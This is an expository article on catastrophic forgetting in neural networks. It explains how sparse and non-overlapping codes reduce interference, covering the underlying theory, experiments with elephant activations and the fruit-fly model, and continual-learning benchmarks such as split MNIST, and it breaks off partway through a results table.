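# Sparse and non-overlapping codes in continual learning: how they reduce forgetting, how this is tested, and what they cost

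## What catastrophic forgetting is, and what sparse and non-overlapping codes are

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the abrupt loss of what an artificial neural network has learned when it is trained on something new. It hinders continual learning, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose make-up changes over time. A quick update on new data alone tends to damage a large network, so companies often retrain the whole network from scratch on all their data. This is expensive because a large network needs long training on a great deal of data.

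One of the oldest remedies for catastrophic forgetting is to use sparse and non-overlapping codes. A code is the pattern of activity that an input produces in the network. Codes are sparse when each input activates only a few units, and non-overlapping when different material activates different units. Codes can have one property without the other, but when they have both, new learning should disturb less of the old.

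### Units, weights and gradient steps

A neural network turns one set of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units, and each unit holds a single number, called its activity. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The output layer holds the answer, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". Every connection between two units has a weight, which multiplies the activity passing along that connection. The receiving unit adds up these products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns any negative sum into zero.

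The simplest networks have only an input and an output layer. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described networks with "hidden" units between these layers, and backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. A hidden layer's code for an input, which many papers call a "representation", is the activity that the input produces across that layer. The weights that turn the code into an output are called the read-out.

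Training changes the weights. A loss function L measures how far the output is from the right answer, and backpropagation computes, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if w grew. A gradient step moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The loss covers only the current examples, so the step can worsen the network's answers to examples from earlier training.

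Ordinary training avoids this by shuffling the data. Computing the slope over a whole dataset at every step would be too slow. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* describes an image classifier that takes 450,000 steps on 1.28 million pictures, where using every picture at each step would take 5,000 times as much computation as using 256. Each step therefore uses a small sample. If the sample is random, its slope is right on average for the whole dataset, and old and new material affect the weights in proportion to their share of the data. If the data are sorted, with all the cats first and then all the dogs, a long run of steps adjusts the weights for dogs alone. The standard recipe, as the machine-learning writer Raschka describes it, is to reshuffle the data at the start of every pass "to prevent cycles". According to TU Berlin's *Why ML Training Re-Shuffles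 Data*, reshuffling also speeds up training, and practitioners relied on this for decades before mathematicians proved it.

In a task sequence, the datasets are not shuffled together. The network trains on one, then on another, and can no longer use the first. People learn this way all the time. In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, the psychologist Robert French (1997) wrote that he still vividly remembered his grandfather's kitchen table, though he had not seen it for twenty years and had seen thousands of other tables since.

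### The demonstrations of 1989 and 1990

Early researchers expected a network trained on a sequence of tasks to forget something, but they were hopeful that the damage would be limited. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and two co-authors speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small backpropagation network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts and tested it on both sets after each round. Within one to five rounds, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was 0%. In the first rounds, the network got worse even at 1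 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried different numbers of hidden units, different learning rates, longer training on the ones and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough.

The word "catastrophic" came from a comparison with people. In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the task from a 1959 study, in which volunteers learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same cue words with new partners. The volunteers still recalled more than half of the first list after mastering the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

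*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) independently reported the same result in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from unfamiliar ones also either fell or went up and down, whereas in people it improves.

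The same network learned both word lists when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them, so these failures were not caused by too little capacity. Van de Ven and colleagues make the general point that interleaved training succeeds where sequential training of an identical network fails. The 1980s network is also not the only design that forgets this way. *Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations* (2024) repeated the ones-then-twos test on an associative memory model, and the error on the ones went from 0% to 100%.

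Addition follows a rule, so a network that learned the rule could practise the twos without forgetting the ones. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (Ruiz-Garcia, 2021) tests this with a network that works through two binary numbers digit by digit. Its 16 adjustable weights form a table that gives, for any two digits and a carry, the digit to write down and the next carry. The network trained for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos. The error on both sets fell during both phases, so practice on the twos also improved the ones. Ruiz-Garcia had built most of the procedure into the network, which makes it a poor model of learning in general. Still, the result shows that sharing weights need not cause forgetting, since both sets of sums used the same few weights and required the same values. Completely separating the weights would have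 prevented forgetting, but it would also have prevented the improvement.

Catastrophic forgetting is one form of the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network must keep what it has learned (stability) while remaining able to learn more (plasticity), and measures that help the first often hurt the second. Freezing every weight prevents forgetting but also prevents new learning. Using a separate network for each task also prevents forgetting, provided that something indicates which task an input belongs to, but then no task can benefit from what was learned on another.

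Most current remedies leave the network's codes as they are. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier material into later training, which restores some of the shuffling lost when tasks are learned in sequence. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls access to old data the most reliable remedy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights, with larger penalties for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. Other methods add new units or modules for each new task and protect the old ones.

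### From the look-up table to the fully distributed code

Changing the codes themselves means choosing a point between two extremes. One extreme is a look-up table, which has a separate entry for every item. Adding an entry does not disturb the old ones, so nothing is forgotten. But the table cannot generalise, because it holds nothing for an input that is not already in it. Földiák (2002) points out in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* that a system that distinguishes its experiences finely enough will never meet exactly the same one twice, and so will never use any of its past experience.

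A fully distributed code is at the other end, with a large part of the layer taking part in coding every input. Similar inputs get similar codes, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other, even when it shouldn't. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed forgetting on this overlap between codes, and wrote of generalisation and freedom from forgetting that "you can't have it both ways". Rolls and Treves (1990) described the same trade-off for neurons. When neurons are broadly tuned, meaning that each responds to many different things, the memories in an associative network interfere with each other.

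Földiák orders codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units active at once. A local code has one active unit per item, like the letter keys on a keyboard. A dense code has about half its units active, like the strings of ones and zeros that represent letters inside a computer. A sparse code has a low ratio, but more than one active unit. The table below applies this to a layer of 100 on-off units, and its last three columns give Földiák's judgments.

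| Code | Active units per input | Distinct codes available | Speed of learning | Generalisation | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 100 | very fast | none | none |
| Sparse | 5 | about 75 million | fast | good | controlled |
| Dense | about 50 | about 10³⁰ | slow | good | strong |

The third column shows that having five active units instead of the look-up table's one raises the number of possible codes from a hundred to tens of millions, far more than most tasks need. Two of those codes can still share few or no active units. The sparse row's "good" for generalisation is open to dispute. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* accepts that sparse codes have advantages but finds that they come with trade-offs, the worst being weaker generalisation.

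### Sparse codes that overlap, and other uses of "sparse"

Unlike sparsity, which is a property of a single code, overlap is measured between two codes. French measured it by taking the smaller of each unit's two activities and averaging these values over the layer. For the codes (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is their average, 0.3.

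Sparse codes can still overlap. Suppose that an input from an old task and an input from a new task both have the code (1, 0, 0, 0), which is as sparse as a four-unit layer allows. Because the codes are identical, the read-out gives both inputs the same answer, and whatever it learns about the new input overwrites its answer to the old one. If the new input's code were (0, 0, 1, 0), there would be no overlap. Codes can also be dense without overlapping. Half the units are active in each of the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which makes them dense by Földiák's standard, but no unit is active in both.

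French's measure averages over all the units, including the silent ones, so the two identical sparse codes score only 0.25, while a code in which all four units are fully active scores 1 against itself. A low score can therefore mean that two codes use different units, or only that both are sparse. Dividing the shared activity by the total activity of one of the codes distinguishes the two cases.

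Sparsity makes low overlap more likely. If a layer of 1,000 units picked 50 at random for each input, two inputs would share 2.5 active units on average, or 5% of the units active for each. With 500 active units, they would share 250, or half. But a trained network does not pick at random, and it may use the same few units for every input. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, distinguish sparseness, which is measured across the units for a single input, from selectivity, which is measured across many inputs for a single unit. A layer in which the same 50 units respond to every input has a sparse code but no selective units. The other 950 are dead units, which no input activates and which never learn.

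"Sparse" can also describe the weights. In a sparse network, most weights are zero, usually because someone has pruned them. Its units may still all be active for every input, since a unit with three incoming connections can be active as often as one with three hundred. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of sparsity from sparse codes, and both from sparse gradients, which are zero for most weights, so a training step leaves those weights unchanged.

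A method can also restrict the updates directly, whatever the codes look like. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) trains only a small, selected set of weights in a special memory layer of a language model. The paper cites earlier work in which as little as 0.01% of a model's weights accounted for its performance on a given task, so there may be little need to change the rest. *Beyond Static Models* reports that restricted updates reduce forgetting at every stage of language-model training. But *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (2025) compared sparse and dense updates in an image-classifying network called CobwebNN and found no substantial difference in retention or new learning. The paper calls the result inconclusive and suggests that other features of the network dominated.

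Changing few weights protects old knowledge only if that knowledge does not depend on them. A training step that changes one weight in a thousand can still ruin performance on an earlier task that relied on that weight. Similarly, two codes with only one active unit each can still overlap if they use the same unit.

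## Theory: how shared active units turn new learning into forgetting

A training step on one input can change a network's outputs for other inputs, because all the outputs depend on the same weights. Researchers call this side effect interference. Its size follows from the gradient descent update rule.

### The effect of one training step

Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, and suppose for simplicity that the network has only one output. It now takes a gradient step on a new input, x_t, whose target is y. If the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(f(x_t) − y)², then the slope of the loss with respect to the output is just the error, e = f(x_t) − y. The slope with respect to a weight w_i is this error times the rate at which f(x_t) changes with that weight. The step therefore changes the weight by

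Δw_i = −η · e · ∂f(x_t)/∂w_i

The output on some other input x depends on the same weights. If the step is small, that output changes by roughly the sum of each weight's change times the rate at which f(x) changes with the weight:

change in f(x) ≈ −η · e · Σ_i [∂f(x)/∂w_i · ∂f(x_t)/∂w_i]

Interference is thus the product of the step size, the error on the new input and a sum over the weights. This sum, called the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of two gradients. A weight contributes to it only if both outputs depend on that weight.

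*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* defines what a continual learner needs in terms of the kernel. When x is x_t, the kernel must not be zero, or the step would correct nothing. A kernel of zero for all other inputs would prevent forgetting but also generalisation, as in a look-up table, so the paper requires only that the kernel be close to zero for inputs unlike x_t.

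The formula becomes simpler when the code is fixed and only a linear read-out learns. The output is then f(x) = Σ w_i φ_i(x), where φ_i(x) is the activity of unit i. The rate at which the output changes with w_i is just φ_i(x), so

change in f(x) = −η · e · Σ_i φ_i(x) · φ_i(x_t)

This holds exactly for a step of any size. The sum measures overlap by multiplying each unit's two activities and adding the results. If units are either on or off, it counts the units that are active in both codes. French's measure uses the smaller of the two activities instead of their product, but if activities are never negative, both measures are zero exactly when no unit is active in both codes.

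### A worked example with four units

Suppose an old input has the code (1, 1, 0, 0) and the target 1. The read-out weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) give the right answer, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A new input has the code (0, 1, 1, 0) and the target −1. Its output is 0.5, so the error is 1.5. With η = 0.5, a single step lowers the weights of the two active units by 0.75 each. The weights are now (0.5, −0.25, −0.75, 0), which give the correct output of −1 for the new input. But the output for the old input is now 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 instead of 1.

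The old output moved half as far as the new one because the old code shares one of the new code's two active units. For any pair of on-off codes, a full correction to the new output moves the old output by the size of the correction times the fraction of the new code's active units that the old code shares. If the new code had been (0, 0, 1, 1), that fraction would have been zero. The step would have lowered the last two weights to −0.5 each and left the old output at 1.

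A network's output can change without changing its answer. If the network answers "yes" for positive outputs and "no" for negative ones, an output of 0.25 is still a correct "yes". Suppose a third input then arrives with the code (1, 0, 0, 1) and the target −1. Training the network to produce that target moves the output for the old input from 0.25 to −0.5, which flips the answer to "no". Accuracy can therefore hold steady while outputs move toward zero, then drop suddenly when they cross it.

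The first two inputs overlap, but the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) fit both, giving 1 for the old input and −1 for the new one. A network that trained on the two in turn would learn both answers, because each correction would disturb the other answer half as much as the correction before it. In a task sequence the old input never comes back, so the network never corrects the error that learning the new input caused in the old answer.

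### How often random codes collide

If each code consists of k units picked at random from n, each unit in the first code has a k/n chance of being in the second. Two codes therefore share k · k/n = k²/n units on average. The table shows this overlap for a layer of 1,000 units.

| Active units per code (k) | Shared units, on average | Pairs that share none | Average share of a correction that reaches an old answer | Units that 100 codes touch |
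|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | about 90% | 1% | about 63% |
| 50 | 2.5 | about 7% | 5% | about 99% |
| 500 | 250 | practically none | 50% | all |

With ten active units, most pairs of codes share no units. But a hundred such codes together use nearly two thirds of the layer's units, so a new code has less than one chance in 20,000 of avoiding them all. A new item therefore disturbs about one old item in ten, usually by only a tenth of the new item's correction. Sparse random codes keep interference small, but they do not give each item its own weights.

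Even small damage to an old answer adds up over many new items. Suppose 100 new items each need a correction of the same size. If all the corrections point the same way, an old answer moves on average by one whole correction. If they are equally likely to point up or down, they partly cancel, and the typical movement is about a third of a correction. With 500 active units, the typical movement would be about five corrections, even with this cancelling. By this calculation, the cancelling that Hinton and his co-authors hoped for is enough only when the codes overlap little.

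In a trained network, collisions can be much more common than this. If 900 of the 1,000 units are dead, n is effectively 100, and two codes with ten active units each share one unit on average instead of 0.1. Similar inputs also share more units than they would by chance.

### Fixed sparse codes that still forget

Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, tested how sparse a code has to be to prevent forgetting. Their network multiplies the input by random numbers and sorts the results into grids of bins, and only the bins nearest to each result become active. Since this code never changes and only a linear read-out learns, overlap is the only source of interference. The network had to learn a wavy curve from a stream of points that drifted back and forth along it. With ordinary gradient descent, it stopped forgetting only when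 the code was so sparse that just 40 of 9,000 units (less than 0.5%) were active.

Liu and colleagues explain that even sparse codes usually overlap. For random codes with 40 active units, about 19% of pairs share no active units in a layer of 1,000 units, compared with 84% in a layer of 9,000. These figures are only a rough guide to the codes Liu and colleagues used, which are not random because neighbouring points share bins by design. Making the code sparser lowered the error of gradient descent at every stage, but sparsity alone was not enough until it was extreme.

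Liu and colleagues' own method eliminates forgetting differently, by keeping two running totals: one of the products of every pair of activities, and one of the activities times the targets. It uses these to calculate the read-out weights that best fit all the data so far. In the four-unit example, it would find weights that give both answers, despite the shared unit. Sparsity then mainly saves computation, because each new input requires recalculating only the weights of its active units. The method needs a lot of memory, since the total for pairs has 81 million entries with 9,000 units. It also requires a linear read-out and a code that never changes. On six simulated control tasks, an agent that used the method to predict its surroundings did as well as or better than one whose neural network kept retraining on all past data. Liu and colleagues had not tried it on images.

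Loxley (2020), in *A Sparse Code Increases the Speed and Efficiency of Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, also trained a linear read-out on fixed codes. The read-out learned four tasks in sequence, each of which involved following a dragonfly through a series of video frames. It followed the dragonfly perfectly in the last task and less well in the earlier ones. With raw pixels as input, it did worse on all the earlier tasks than a simple tracker that always moves as close to the dragonfly as it can. A sparse code reduced the forgetting considerably, but so did a code with uncorrelated, non-sparse features.

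Codes with no active unit in common always avoid interference in the read-out, but a dense code can avoid it too. The interference formula multiplies the two codes' activities unit by unit and adds the products, which can cancel if some activities are negative. For example, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) each use both units, but their products are 1 and −1, so training the read-out on one leaves its answer to the other unchanged. Pixel brightness is never negative, so its products cannot cancel.

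To stop the forgetting entirely, Loxley divided the code into blocks and gave each task its own. More blocks allow more tasks, but each block must be large enough to hold a task. Tracking stayed optimal with 8 blocks of raw pixels but not with 16. A sparse code allowed 128 blocks, and one with 2.25 times as many features as the image has pixels allowed 256. The network also needs some signal to identify which block to use.

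### The fruit fly separation theorem

The smell circuit of the fruit fly separates its inputs without any such signal. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2023), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning*, modelled this circuit and proved that, under certain conditions, it can learn classes in sequence without losing the earlier ones. Fixed random connections lead from the input to a much larger layer, where top-k activation keeps the k most active units and silences the rest. In the fly, about 100 of 2,000 neurons stay active for any one smell. The read-out has one set of weights for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

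How the read-out learns matters as much as the code. The perceptron, a learning rule from 1958, changes weights only after a mistake. It adds the input's code to the weights of the right class and subtracts it from the weights of the class it wrongly chose. Shen and colleagues construct a case in which this rule fails badly. They use seven codes in a layer of eight units. Each code has four active units, and any two codes share exactly two active units. Each code is its own class, and the classes arrive one at a time.

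The perceptron first copies the first code into the weights of class 1, so the first item scores 4 for its own class. The second item then scores 2 for class 1 and 0 for class 2, so it is misclassified. To correct this, the rule adds the second code to the weights of class 2 and subtracts it from those of class 1. The first item now scores 2 for both classes, so they tie. Learning class 3 weakens class 2 in the same way, and the pattern continues until only the last class is intact. If each class had kept its own code as its weights, every item would score 4 for the right class and 2 for every other.

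If some set of weights separates the classes by a clear margin, the perceptron is guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes, whatever the order of the data. Shen and colleagues point out that this guarantee is of little use in a task sequence, because each new class raises the limit. The perceptron may need to make some of the extra mistakes on examples of earlier classes, which no longer appear.

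The fly model strengthens the weights from the active units to the right class and leaves all others unchanged, without subtracting from any. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2021), tested the effect of adding subtraction on handwritten digits. With subtraction, the network learned to tell two digits apart faster at first, but it also forgot faster. The effect was stronger for 3 and 5, which look alike, than for 3 and 4.

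Because the model only adds, the weights of each class become proportional to the average code of its members. For these averages to be good enough for classification, the theorem requires that a code overlap more, on average, with the codes of its own class than with those of any other class. The gap between these two average overlaps is called the separation.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

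- The data consist of a limited number of typical inputs, or prototypes. Their labels can be arbitrary.
- No two prototypes are too alike. Their similarity, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is at most ξ, which is less than 1.
- The coding step is fixed, and every code has k active units.
- Two codes share at most a fraction f(ξ) of their active units, where f describes how the coding step turns similarity between inputs into overlap between codes.

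If the largest class has N₀ prototypes, then by the theorem the separation is at least 1/N₀ − f(ξ). Each prototype overlaps completely with itself and makes up at least 1/N₀ of its own class, so its average overlap with that class is at least 1/N₀ of the active units. Its overlap with the members of any other class is at most f(ξ). As long as 1/N₀ is larger than f(ξ), the averages classify every prototype correctly, regardless of training order.

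Sparsity lowers f, the overlap between the codes for two inputs. For one common kind of random connection, f(s) is roughly (k/m)^(1−s), where k is the number of active units, m is the size of the layer and s is the similarity of the inputs. For unrelated inputs, s is 0 and f is k/m, the same overlap as chance. If 5% of the units are active, f is about 0.22 for prototypes with a similarity of 0.5, so the theorem covers classes of up to four prototypes. For a similarity of 0.8, f is about 0.55, and the theorem covers only classes with a single prototype. If 0.1% of the units are active, the limit rises to 31 prototypes for a similarity of 0.5 and to three for a similarity of 0.8.

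These classes are small, so the theorem alone does not explain how the model can learn thousands of varied photographs. In image tests, Shen and colleagues' model forgot less than three established methods, but they first passed the images through a network already trained on other data. The separation also depends on the code staying fixed. And since the weights can only grow, they would all eventually reach their maximum of 1. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues suggest slowly decaying all the weights, which would be a gradual form of forgetting.

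### When the network learns its code as well

Most networks train their hidden layers along with the read-out. A step on a new input can then change the old input's code, as well as the weights that read it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* works out the kernel for a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit j adds up its inputs to get a sum, a_j, and an activation function σ turns the sum into the unit's activity, σ(a_j). The read-out multiplies this by a weight u_j. The kernel is then

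Σ_j σ(a_j) · σ(a_j′) + (x · x_t + 1) · Σ_j u_j² · σ′(a_j) · σ′(a_j′)

where a_j is the unit's sum for the old input x, a_j′ is its sum for the new input x_t, and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The part before the plus sign is the overlap of the two codes, as before. The part after it comes from the weights leading into the hidden layer. These weights affect the output only through the hidden units, so their contribution depends on how strongly each unit reacts to a small change in its sum, which is what the slope measures. It also grows with the similarity of the inputs themselves, x · x_t. (The last line of the published proof replaces each unit's own u_j² with the total of all the squared read-out weights. That is a slip, but the argument does not depend on it.)

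A sparse code makes the overlap part small, but not necessarily the slope part. The paper's example is tanh, an S-shaped activation function that passes through zero. A tanh unit whose summed input is zero outputs zero, but its slope there is 1, its maximum. The unit adds nothing to the old answer now, but a small change to its incoming weights would make it active.

The problem is less severe for ReLU, the common function that turns negative sums into zero. A ReLU unit with a negative sum has zero activity and zero slope, so it adds nothing to either part of the kernel. If two codes in a one-layer ReLU network share no active units, a sufficiently small step on one does not affect the other. But if a unit has an activity of 0.01 for both inputs, it adds only 0.0001 to the overlap, while its slope is 1 for both, so it counts in full in the slope part. Codes that share many faintly active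 units can therefore interfere even when their overlap is small.

### Elephant activation functions

The paper's remedy is an activation function that is close to zero, and also nearly flat, for most sums:

elephant(z) = h / (1 + |z/a|^d)

The graph is a single hump around zero, with height h, a width set by a, and sides that get steeper as d increases. A unit of this kind responds only to sums within a narrow window, so two inputs both activate it only if they produce nearly the same sum.

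The paper proves that in the limit where the sides become vertical, the kernel is exactly zero for any two inputs whose sums differ by more than 2a in every hidden unit, because no unit can then have both inputs in its window. This condition is demanding, since it fails if the sums are closer than that in even one unit. The limit would also be useless in practice, because vertical sides make the slope zero almost everywhere and gradient descent could not train the incoming weights. The experiments use a d of 4 or 8.

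In the simplest experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units learned one full wave of a sine curve from 200 points, presented once each from left to right. Afterwards, the mean squared error over the whole curve was 0.473 with ReLU, 0.446 with tanh and 0.008 with the elephant function. A network that always output zero would score 0.5, so the ReLU and tanh networks had kept almost nothing. A network trained with a penalty that made its codes sparse did only slightly better than ReLU, with an error of 0.406.

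The paper's main tests are in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Such an agent can forget even within a single task. As it improves, it stops visiting situations it once met often, and its training targets shift because they depend on its own changing estimates. The usual protection is a large replay buffer of past experience. On four simple control tasks, the paper shrank this buffer from 10,000 stored steps to as few as 32. Performance stayed high with the elephant function but dropped sharply with every other activation function tested, including three designed to produce sparse codes.

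The paper also reports tests on ten Atari video games with a buffer of a million steps. The learning methods were DQN, which estimates the future reward of each possible action, and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. The table gives the average final scores over five runs.

| Game | DQN, ReLU | DQN, elephant | Rainbow, ReLU | Rainbow, elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 309 | 912 | 300 | 402 |
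| Battlezone | 21,664 | 26,176 | 24,104 | 19,600 |
| Bowling | 44 | 44 | 27 | 24 |
| Double Dunk | −1.9 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Frostbite | 3,074 | 6,001 | 2,825 | 3,961 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 12,996 | 28,411 | 24,583 | 25,421 |
| Name This Game | 3,573 | 4,847 | 12,321 | 11,384 |
| Phoenix | 4,346 | 11,110 | 6,442 | 26,033 |
| Q*bert | 11,081 | 15,454 | 14,477 | 16,160 |
| River Raid | 9,560 | 14,339 | 10,054 | 9,563 |

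With DQN, the elephant function scored higher than ReLU in eight of the ten games, and two or three times as high in some of them. With Rainbow, it scored higher in only five. It had no significant advantage in simulated robot tasks with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly. The best width ranged from about 0.1 in Battlezone to about 1.2 in Q*bert, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it.

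Game scores are also an indirect measure of forgetting, especially when a buffer of a million steps guards against it. The small-buffer tests are better evidence. The paper did check the mechanism in the Atari networks by comparing the gradients of different training examples. Their inner products stayed near zero with the elephant function, whereas some were clearly nonzero with ReLU. But only the last hidden layer used the elephant function, and the layers below it kept ReLU, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the whole network used it.

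### From one step to a whole task

The single-step formula covers only one of the thousands of steps it takes to learn a task. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2021) extends it to whole tasks by assuming that the gradients of the output stay the same throughout training, which is approximately true of extremely wide networks. Such a network behaves like a linear read-out on a fixed code, where the code for an input is the gradient of the output for that input, with one entry for every weight in the network.

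Doan and colleagues find the main directions in which each task's gradients vary. They then build an overlap matrix from the inner products of every main direction of the old task with every main direction of the new one. The matrix's largest singular value, c, is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two sets of directions. It is 1 if the tasks share a direction and 0 if every direction of one task is at right angles to every direction of the other. In the four-unit example, where each task has only one direction, c is 0.5 for the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and 0 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

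They measure forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in the outputs on the old task. After one later task, it is at most

s² · c² · r²

where s is the spread of the old task's gradients along their main direction, and r reflects how much of the new task the network still had to learn. If the network already solves the new task, r is zero and nothing is lost, however much the tasks overlap. This is the single-step formula on a larger scale, with r in the role of the error and c in the role of the overlap. It is only an upper limit, though, so a large c makes severe forgetting possible without making it certain. How forgetting depends on the similarity of tasks is a more complicated matter.

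According to the formula, forgetting can also be reduced without changing the codes, by making the inner products zero. Orthogonal gradient descent does this by storing gradients from old tasks and removing from every new step the part that points along them. Doan and colleagues improved the method by storing the main directions of the gradients instead of randomly chosen gradients. They tested it on 15 tasks that used the same handwritten digits rotated to different angles. Methods with a smaller c lost less accuracy on the first task. Average forgetting over the sequence was 29.6 percentage points with ordinary training, 16.5 with orthogonal gradient descent and 11.7 with the improved version.

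The same experiments show where the assumption of constant gradients fails. On a sequence of small photographs, the kernel hardly changed after the first task, and the improved method had the least forgetting, at 5.4 points. A rival method that recalculates its old-task gradients during training had 31.4 points. On the digit sequences, the kernel kept drifting as training went on, so the stored gradients became out of date. The rival method did better there, with 9.9 points of forgetting on the rotated digits.

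Drift matters for sparse codes too, because a step of ordinary size can change which units are active. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of 0.5 and −0.6. For the old input (1, 1) its sum is −0.1, so the unit is inactive. For the new input (1, 0) its sum is 0.5, so it is active. The inputs do not share this unit, and its slope for the old input is zero, so the single-step formula predicts no interference. But if a step on the new input raises the first weight by 0.3, the sum for the old input becomes 0.2, and the unit now contributes to the output for that input. With top-k activation, it could also push one of the old input's original units out of the top k.

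## Dataset sequences used to test continual learning

Researchers measure how much a network forgets by training it on a sequence of tasks and testing it along the way. They usually make the sequence by dividing up or altering an existing dataset. Two papers can use the same images in the same order and report very different scores for the same method, because the network gets help in only one of them.

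### The rules of a test

After each task, the experimenter tests the network on new examples from every task so far. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) shows the typical result for a network with no protection against forgetting. The network learns to tell apart the two handwritten digits in each of five pairs, one pair after another. Accuracy on each pair starts at chance, rises to nearly 100% when the network trains on that pair, and drops close to chance once it trains on the next.

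The strictest tests don't let the network keep any old data. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that develops a diagnostic system and passes it to another hospital, which refines it on its own patients without seeing the original records. Many other tests let a method store some old examples for replay, which makes a large difference. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), replaying one stored image per digit worked better on the hardest version of the digit test than EWC or any other method tested that penalizes weight changes.

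The number of passes through each task's data also varies. On the same five pairs of digits, *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used 4 passes per task, *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) used 10, and Farquhar and Gal used up to 120. More passes mean more training steps that can damage performance on old tasks. In online tests, each example appears only once. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) also lists tests with blurred task boundaries, where some classes appear in more than one task.

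### Permuted and split images

Most of the standard sequences come from MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Permuted MNIST dates back to *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013). In every task, the network must recognise all ten digits, but each task has its own rule for scrambling the pixels, which applies to every image in that task. For example, the rule might move the top left pixel to the centre. The scrambled images look like noise to a person, but a simple network has no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours, so it can learn any one scrambled task as easily as the original.

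Rotated MNIST is a milder variant that keeps the digits' shapes intact. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a replication of earlier work on EWC, rotates the digits a further 10° for each task, from 0° to 90°.

Split MNIST, which Zenke and colleagues introduced, keeps the images unchanged and divides the digits into pairs. The network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Split CIFAR-10 and split CIFAR-100 divide up their classes in the same way, but use small colour photographs of subjects such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes with 5,000 training photographs each, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 each. The table gives the usual versions.

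| Sequence | Tasks | Classes per task | Training images per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 10 (the same digits every time) | 60,000 |
| Split MNIST | 5 | 2 | about 12,000 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 or 20 | 10 or 5 | 5,000 or 2,500 |

### Three questions about the same digit

Van de Ven and Tolias point out that researchers can run any of these sequences in three ways, depending on what they tell the network at test time and what they ask it. For a handwritten 1 from split MNIST, the questions are:

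- Task-incremental: this image comes from the first task, so is it a 0 or a 1?
- Domain-incremental: is this the first or the second digit of its pair? (With these pairs, that amounts to asking whether it is even or odd.)
- Class-incremental: which of the ten digits is this?

In the class-incremental version of permuted MNIST, the model must identify both the digit and the scrambling rule, which makes a hundred possible answers. Hsu and colleagues independently proposed much the same three categories, and van de Ven and colleagues report that these categories also apply to data without clear boundaries between tasks.

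The table shows the average accuracy that van de Ven and Tolias measured over all five tasks of split MNIST at the end of training. All the methods used networks of the same size.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one task after another | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
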